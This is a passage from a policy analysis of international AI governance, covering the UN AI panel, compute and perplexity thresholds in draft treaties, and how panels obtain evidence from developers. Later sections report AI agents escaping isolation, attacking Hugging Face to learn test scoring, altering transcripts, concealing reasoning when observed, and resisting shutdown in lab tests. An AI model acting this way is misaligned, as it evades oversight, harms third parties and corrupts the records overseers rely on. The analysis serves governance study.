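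At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, as co-chairs. The panel presents an annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution set up as a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. It can publish thematic briefs between reports and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its remit excludes military AI, which would be a serious gap for a treaty whose parties mainly feared each other's armed forces.

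UN staff help with the drafting, but the panel's findings do not need UN approval. The resolution provided no new money but invited donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed, according to the preliminary report released on 1 July by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel's report does not settle in what sense the panel is independent.

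### Two earlier designs

In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which proposed that the UN lead a broad assessment of AI while independent scientists continued a narrower one on the risks of advanced systems. The work has since been divided in much this way. The UN AI Panel covers subjects ranging from farming to children's rights, and the *International AI Safety Report* no longer covers the broader subjects.

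Diplomats followed a design from Oxford less closely. While they were negotiating the resolution, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council of 40 member states, a committee of 15 to 20 experts, and four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each. If nobody sat on two of these bodies, there would be 75 to 100 experts in total. The Oxford researchers wanted to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy, and a council would have given governments a formal role.

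The final resolution creates no council. It gives the 40 seats to experts and lets them set up working groups if they need any. This makes the UN AI Panel more like the ozone panels than the IPCC, since governments appoint the members and receive the report but do not edit it. Because governments do not negotiate the text, ministers may find the report easier to ignore. The panel's 40 members also have to cover a field for which the Oxford design might have used twice as many people.

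### What the panel may say

The resolution asks for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula much like the IPCC's. Experts may say what is likely to happen if governments adopt a policy, but not that governments should adopt it. For example, the panel could report that models above a certain size usually pass a test of hacking skill and that a ban on training them would delay such models by about a year, but it could not recommend the ban.

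That rule allows a panel to set out options, as the ozone panels do, but not to make recommendations like TEAP's on exemptions. Experts would need a different mandate to assess individual training runs under an AI treaty.

In practice, the line between assessment and recommendation is blurry. The preliminary report states that "proactive investment is needed" after noting how few languages and cultures AI serves well. It also calls a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". Both statements are in effect recommendations. Most governments can easily accept them, but a similar sentence about capping the size of training runs would have met far more opposition.

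The report represents a "broad consensus" of the members, so no member had to endorse every point. Forty people from different disciplines could hardly have finished in a few months otherwise. But readers cannot tell which findings all the members accept and which a sizeable minority would have dropped. TEAP records minority views, and IPCC authors state how confident they are. In its executive summary, the UN panel warns that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" without indicating how likely the members think this is. "May" could mean a 1 per cent chance or a 50 per cent chance, and governments would presumably respond to those very differently.

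### What the preliminary report found

The panel's central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Developers also set the risk thresholds at which they restrict a model, and no outsider verifies those thresholds. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel concludes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

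The report also describes how few countries and companies build advanced AI. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models. A treaty on frontier AI could therefore cover most of the hardware even if very few countries signed it. But most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so they would have to accept much of what a panel told them without being able to check it.

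The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity, the environment, the AI supply chain and the long-term effects on people and societies. For example, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect.

Two of the gaps are directly relevant to a treaty. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel says the extent of this risk is poorly understood. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence on how well they work. A treaty's drafters would most want to know how much training compute, or what level of capability, makes a model dangerous, but the list does not mention this. The panel offers its gaps only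 as examples, so the omission does not mean that its members have an answer.

Much of this agrees with the *International AI Safety Report*, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two efforts were independent. Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report. The UN panel also cites that report for several of its main claims, including the warning that governments that wait for firm evidence may act too late.

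### An hour in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the panel released its report. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists one hour for the panel's presentation.

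Delegates had little time to prepare, whereas the plan for the first ozone assessment was to give governments the evidence at least eight months before they met. The web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the full text only in English and French, and just the executive summary in the UN's other four official languages.

The Dialogue produced no negotiated commitments. Its co-chairs published a summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI could do much for development if governments weigh its risks and build capacity; gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit; governments must protect human rights, especially those of children; and no country or company can govern AI alone, with the UN being a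 good place to meet.

The panel had covered most of the same topics, but those four areas don't include its warnings about deceptive models and loss of control. Delegations may have found the warnings too contentious, or they may have cared more about getting access to AI, since few of the 163 countries build frontier models. Either way, a one-hour presentation probably changed few minds.

The Center on International Cooperation (2026) reports in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* that the co-chairs also acknowledged that governments still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the panel's first full report is due in time for it. The new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors because they must get governments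 to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will inform the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel continues.

### What speed costs

Both AI groups work to a yearly schedule, much faster than the older panels.

| Body | Time between full reports | Review before publication | Who settles the summary |
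|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Six to seven years | Experts, then experts and governments, then governments again | Governments, line by line |
| Ozone scientific panel | Up to four years | Comments on first drafts, then an external review | The scientists |
| *International AI Safety Report* | About one year | Specialists, then government nominees, companies and others | The chair and writers |
| UN AI Panel | One year (planned) | For the preliminary report, discussion among members | The members, by broad consensus |

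The pace of AI makes a yearly schedule sensible. At the slower rate in the UN panel's report, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months. Tasks would become about three times as long in one year (2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3), more than 100 times as long in four years, and more than 2,000 times as long in an IPCC cycle of six and a half years. The trend may well not last that long, but a panel that reported every four years would often describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

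Even a yearly report quickly goes out of date. In July the UN panel gave 45 per cent as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge. In November Anthropic reported 74 per cent for its newest model, but that model used tools, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

The UN panel saved time mainly by skipping steps. In about three months, its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. In their account of the process, they mention no outside reviewers and postpone wider consultation with experts until after publication. The IPCC's much narrower report on cities will have taken two years from the authors' first meeting to approval, with two rounds of outside review.

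The preliminary report contains small mistakes that show how quickly it was written. It attributes articles of the European Convention on Human Rights to the European Court, refers readers interested in testing to the wrong section, and describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". None of these mistakes affects a finding, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught them and might also have questioned some of the numbers. Slower review doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. The IPCC published the false date for the Himalayan glaciers even though its reviewers had questioned it.

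Speed also affects what a panel can cite. The 2026 ozone assessment could cite only papers that journals had accepted. The UN panel's sources include many preprints (papers released before journal review) and documents from the companies whose products it assesses. If the panel had waited for journals, it could have said little about current models.

The panel produces thematic briefs even faster. In September it issued the first, an "advance unedited version" about a security breach by AI agents that summer, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Another brief, out by November, found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, as the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports.

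A mistake in a brief does limited damage while no binding rule depends on it, but it would matter much more if a treaty limit were based on that brief. The Montreal Protocol's parties receive a report from the technology panel every year and a full assessment at least every four years. An AI treaty could also combine the two kinds of report, on a shorter schedule, using quick briefs to warn governments and requiring a slower, externally reviewed report before they vote to change a limit.

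## What an AI panel would advise on in setting thresholds

Before governments can vote to change a limit on AI, they must decide what it applies to. A compute threshold applies to the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. A capability threshold applies to what the model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. A risk threshold applies to the likelihood and severity of harm that might follow, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model causes an accident killing a thousand people.

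### What experts can settle

Experts can settle most of the questions about compute. They can estimate how many operations a training run took, how many H100s a new chip is equivalent to, and how fast better algorithms are reducing the compute a developer needs. They would have to agree on what to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports a dispute over whether a threshold should include compute used after the main stage of training.

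Nobody can say at what amount of compute a model becomes dangerous. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The proposals mostly agree on how to count operations, but they reflect different views about how soon to expect danger and how cautious to be.

Experts can design a test for a capability threshold and report how a model did, but interpreting the result is harder. Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology questions without being able to help an amateur build a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that leave policymakers in little doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether a model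 helps non-experts do the work. Suppose 2 per cent of volunteers succeed at a harmless stand-in task without the model and 6 per cent succeed with it. Experts can report that the model tripled the success rate and how sure they are of that, but they have no special authority to say whether 6 per cent is too high.

How much risk to accept is a political choice, even if the estimates are good. A panel might put the chance of somebody training a dangerous model at 30 per cent if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, 5 per cent at 10²³ and 1 per cent at 10²². A government that will tolerate a 10 per cent chance should then choose 10²³, and one that will tolerate only 2 per cent should choose 10²². Both accept the same science, but they may differ because one hopes that AI will make up for a shortage of doctors or trusts its own developers more.

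The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full version of its draft treaty in November 2025, and its case for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP combines the two kinds of judgment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, which is a statement about evidence. They conclude that the limit should be conservative because setting it too high could be disastrous, which is a judgment about which mistake is worse. They openly call the numbers rough guesses. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings, about twice as many as in the version Scher presented that August.

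### Who could change the limits in draft treaties

The earliest of these drafts gives experts the most power in the long run. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed banning models above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, though the articles on these reviews set no voting rule. They would also negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would then adjust both thresholds itself. The agency could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It would be judging its own work, because it would also do the research on controlling such systems.

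MIRI's draft agreement bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. It splits the power to change these limits between a technical body and an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The head of the technical body can change a limit for 30 days, and any Council member can veto a change. Scher and colleagues wanted changes to require the consent of as few governments as possible so that the agreement could keep up with the technology.

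Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, which would allow large training runs under strict oversight. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Unless governments defined "unacceptable" first, the institutes' staff would be making that political choice. They would also be judging companies from one another's countries, and a government would probably object to a foreign institute stopping its leading developer.

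In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a draft framework convention that defines its risk thresholds in words, while the other drafts use numbers. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed. This wording does not go out of date when algorithms improve, but two governments can both accept it and still disagree about whether any given model exceeds either level. Parties to the climate convention had a similar disagreement over what counted as "dangerous" interference with the climate. A panel could apply CIGI's convention only after governments had said what risks they would tolerate.

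Another proposal would have experts declare when an intelligence explosion has begun, meaning a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI and progress keeps speeding up. The experts would have to judge a trend rather than a single model, and evidence from 2026 suggests this would be hard. In November OpenAI published a score for each of 13 models dating back to 2022, showing how well the model predicted text before any specialised training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that these scores had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph of these scores was partly an artefact of the measurement. Experts deciding whether to declare an explosion would have had to either risk a false alarm or wait for more data while a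 possible explosion continued.

### A limit that has to keep falling

A fixed compute limit becomes looser every year. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. If a treaty starts with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the parties want it to keep out the same models as before, then after t months the limit should be:

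10²⁴ × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the halving time in months. After two years the results are:

| Halving time | Halvings in 24 months | Limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 4.8 | 3.6 × 10²² |
| 8 months | 3 | 1.25 × 10²³ |
| 14 months | 1.7 | 3.0 × 10²³ |

The panel would therefore advise cutting the limit to about an eighth of its current level, while noting that the right figure could be anywhere from roughly 4 × 10²² to 3 × 10²³. If the parties chose the middle figure and the true halving time was 5 months, the limit would be about three and a half times too high. A figure nearer the bottom of the range would guard against that but ban more harmless work. The panel should give governments the whole range and let them choose. In the dispute over Soviet test yields, American reviewers instead built their own caution into the correction they recommended, which made that caution look like part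 of a measurement.

Miotti's draft treaty proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, and MIRI's draft proposed the same limit two years later. By Ho's central estimate, a developer in late 2025 could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, so the later draft is much more permissive.

The limit on unmonitored hardware would also have to fall. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years, and the treaty would eventually have to cover ordinary computers. That is their main reason for restricting research into better algorithms. If the restriction worked, the limits could stay the same. A panel would then need to estimate how fast algorithms were still improving, and rapid improvement would be a sign that somebody was breaking the restriction.

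Progress also comes in jumps. Ho estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. If a similar advance appeared the month after a yearly review, the limit would be about seven times too high until the next review.

Newer evidence suggests the 8-month figure may now be too slow. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would not have applied to most of the 2026 Claude models.

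Neither this disclosure nor OpenAI's data yields a new halving time. OpenAI's scores improve when it uses more compute and when it uses compute more efficiently, and it has not published enough data to separate the two effects. If the halving time had fallen to 4 months, the limit after two years would be 1.6 × 10²², well below the range in the table. Ho's team also measured performance by how well models predict text, so its estimate leaves out gains from later stages of training. For both reasons, a panel advising today would have good grounds to recommend a figure below the middle of the range.

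### The same advice under three voting rules

Parties to an AI treaty could vote on the panel's advice using a rule like the Montreal Protocol's for adjustments. The treaty might require a two-thirds majority overall, including separate majorities of the countries that host frontier developers and of all other countries. If 10 host countries and 90 others voted, a cut to a threshold would need 67 votes, including 6 from hosts, so five hosts could block it but one could not.

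The ozone timetable would be a bigger problem than the vote. An adjustment becomes binding about 14 months after the proposal circulates. In that time, at Ho's central rate, the compute needed would fall by a further factor of 3.4. A limit that was right when proposed would be more than three times too high when it took effect. The parties could avoid this by voting for a schedule of future cuts, as they did for CFCs, instead of a single number.

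MIRI's arrangement would be much faster, because the head of the technical body could cut the limit to 4 × 10²² FLOP at once. But the United States and China would lose the most from the cut, and either could veto it. If the head's power also covers raising a limit, 30 days is long enough for someone to train a model that would still exist after the Council had restored the old limit. About a thousand H100s can carry out 10²⁴ operations in a month.

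Under IPCC-style consensus, the advice might never reach a vote. Experts could not recommend a limit, and every government would have to accept the summary's wording. Governments would probably approve a sentence saying that developers need less compute each year to train equally capable models, and they might approve the range of halving times. The limit itself would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP until the parties negotiated a new one. After two years, developers could stay within it and train models that would originally have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 Chinese model that their limit was low enough to exclude.

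Under all three rules, a country that blocks a decision keeps the existing limit in place, and that limit gets weaker by itself. Drafters could reverse this by writing a falling limit into the treaty. The limit would halve every 8 months unless the parties voted otherwise, and the panel would advise on whether 8 months was still right. A government that wanted a looser limit would have to win votes for it. However, an automatic schedule could become needlessly strict if progress slowed. A limit that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall in less than four and a half years to 10²² FLOP, the line below which MIRI's draft requires no monitoring.

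### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that this left open how to measure their speed. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to do so in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published some of the company's internal measurements to support it.

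Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better. They measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training for most models, when a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki wrote that major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8.

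He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They did say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which treats that question as political.

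A better pretraining algorithm improves a model's perplexity even if the developer uses no more compute. A perplexity limit would therefore not need to fall every few months to keep up with new algorithms, as a compute limit would. But perplexity would be harder to check, because an inspector would need access to the model itself, whereas they can estimate compute from chips and running time.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's scores and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. Developers under a perplexity limit would therefore put more effort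 into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also manipulate the score.

The evidence supports the first of these objections. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, a difference it attributes mostly to reinforcement learning. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap would miss. Among 19 downloadable models, capability scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year at equal perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the same holds for the leading developers, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might achieve less, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would work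 harder on everything else.

Companies could also easily manipulate perplexity. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity and could still be arbitrarily capable. No company would try anything that crude, but a subtler version might get past an inspector.

A cap that halves the speed of progress may still be worth having. The more immediate difficulty for a treaty panel is that different companies' scores are hard to compare. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to guess. Suppose one model splits a 100-character passage into 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 per token, and another splits it into 20 tokens with an average loss of 0.95. The first model has the lower average, but its total loss is 25 × 0.80 = 20, while the second's is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the second predicted the passage slightly better. OpenAI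 also measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

A panel could keep a secret collection of new text in several languages and subjects, run every company's pretrained models on it, and report the loss per character. Ivanov's results are encouraging because they differed little between code, web pages and other text. The panel could not, however, predict what a model would be able to do at a given score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

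Developers' proposals for measures are useful because only developers had the data. But they also have a stake in which measure governments choose. A cap on pretraining least restricts the company that is best at reinforcement learning, and a company that is ahead may welcome a limit that holds its rivals back. This doesn't mean that Pachocki or Kaplan argued in bad faith, and both disclosed information that competitors can use. Still, a panel should test any proposed measure on several companies' models before recommending it.

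The panel should also expect to replace the measure eventually. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, published in January 2025, Caputo warned that laws based on the scale of training assumed that pretraining drove progress, just as companies were turning to other methods. He was right about that year. OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while its models became far more capable. Then in 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again. A treaty that fixed its measure in 2024 or 2025 could have been measuring the wrong stage of training within a year. If an AI treaty let its parties adjust limits by vote but not definitions, as the Montreal Protocol does, they could not replace the measure until they had ratified an amendment.

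## Where an AI panel's evidence would come from

OpenAI could propose a limit on perplexity because it had years of its own scores, which nobody outside the company could check. The older panels depend less on the people whose conduct they assess. Countries declare their production of and trade in ozone-depleting substances every year, but scientists can check those declarations against measurements of the air, which is how they noticed the unreported CFC-11. The CTBTO gets its data from a network of stations that governments agreed on in the treaty. If one government switched off its own stations, those in other countries would still record a large explosion. IPCC authors mostly rely on published research, so critics can read the same papers.

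An AI panel could gather some evidence without anyone's permission. Anybody can pay to use a released model and test it, and researchers can study the inner workings of models that developers let people download. But companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Outsiders can't see those models, their training data, unpublished test results or the logs of what went wrong.

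### How much the companies hold

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, reports that 22 per cent of papers at leading conferences had at least one industry author in 2000, and 38 per cent did in 2020. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. A panel that worked like the IPCC could therefore read most of the research on AI and still learn little about the largest models.

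More recent counts use a looser category, "notable" models, and show about as high a share coming from companies. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90 per cent of 2024's notable models to companies. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put the figure for 2025 at 91 per cent, and added that the institutions needed for independent assessment "remain embryonic".

Companies have also become less open about how they build models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the drop may come from new questions and newly added companies. Training compute, which most draft treaties would limit, was among the subjects developers disclosed least about.

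### What developers report about themselves

A developer's safety report can draw on the best evidence, since the company's staff can examine every model and every log. Some of these reports are candid. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it detected that it was being observed, as US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) noted in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

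The company chooses what to investigate and what to leave out, and a reader has no way of finding the omissions. Outside review helps a little. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models will sabotage work. But a reviewer who starts from the company's document is also starting from its view of what matters. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements, but elsewhere a developer can stop publishing whenever it likes.

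### Government testers

Government institutes that run their own tests of AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can produce evidence close to what a treaty panel would want. Their staff can give a foreign company's model a task the company did not design and publish the conditions along with the score. Another government can then discount the result if it thinks the conditions were unrealistic.

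However, an institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release or with its safeguards switched off. No British law requires developers to cooperate, so a company unhappy with its results could refuse the next test. The US government could presumably also tell American companies to stop cooperating. A security agency has reasons to keep some findings secret, and China might not accept a panel that relied only on evidence Britain chose to release.

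### Evaluators by invitation

Non-profit groups have had more access to AI companies than any treaty body has. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read the models' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says this access let METR bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR also argues for assessing whole companies periodically instead of individual models at release. That would suit a treaty, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

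The limits of such access became clearer after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test scored them. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and the terms of the investigators' access.

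OpenAI cooperated in many ways. It had planned a two-day visit but brought the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. But OpenAI also decided which dates they would cover. Blumenthal cites a New York Times report that they received data on only one week. The investigators themselves say the agreed period was 18 days, though nearly all the transcripts they read came from the last seven. The agents' earlier incidents in training and their later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure were out of scope. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one.

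METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its dependence on future invitations is probably a bigger problem than money. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted it. They stand by their conclusions, and to their credit they disclosed the pressure. A panel with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back.

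Even full access would not have guaranteed reliable records, because some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. The investigators found such alterations, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Seismograms do not have this problem, because an underground explosion cannot alter the record of itself. A panel that relied on AI transcripts would need developers to keep logs that the models cannot access.

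In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give some of the terms, which the table compares with METR's.

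| Assessment | Scale | What evaluators can examine | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Four companies | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | Companies approve which non-public evidence appears |
| METR, Hugging Face incident | Three people, six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning | OpenAI may redact non-public information |
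| Transluce pilot | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research pilot | Six people, four months | Training, evaluations and internal use, within set limits | OpenAI redacts confidential information; Apollo may describe its limits |

Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors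 can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is ordinary practice in computer security, where early publication helps attackers. But the delay would be awkward if governments had to vote on a training run in the meantime.

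The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of these terms for a treaty, because those models are often the newest. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A treaty could require a developer to send the same unredacted report to the panel.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on the employees who answer their questions. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the different explanations the two sides have given.

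Korbak says OpenAI explained in conversation, not in writing, that the reason for the firing was "the way I communicated with METR", and adds, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its commercial interests. They deny leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press.

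OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

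Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not released its findings and Korbak's account rests on a conversation. Both accounts may also describe the same exchange with METR, which OpenAI could regard as a breach of its information rules and Korbak as part of the job. Wang's case had nothing directly to do with METR, going by the reason she says she was given.

In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what auditors could see. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four assessors it named in November. Auditors' access was narrower than Altman had promised, but nobody has shown that this was connected to the dismissals.

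Whichever account is true, employees will tell evaluators less if they have to guess which answers would get them fired. An AI treaty could reduce the guesswork by listing what staff may tell the panel's assessors and forbidding companies from punishing them for it.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

Developers do not always know what their own models have done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the agents' first problematic behaviour in July and OpenAI's realisation that its models had hacked Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A panel that received reports only from developers would have learned of the attack later than the victim did, so a treaty should let victims report too.

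Researchers outside the company then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. Blumenthal took the posts as evidence of a wider operation than the company had acknowledged. As in the discovery of the missing CFC-11, outsiders found traces in a place they could examine without permission. But a name in a post is weaker proof of origin than a chemical in the air, and the researchers would have found nothing if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network.

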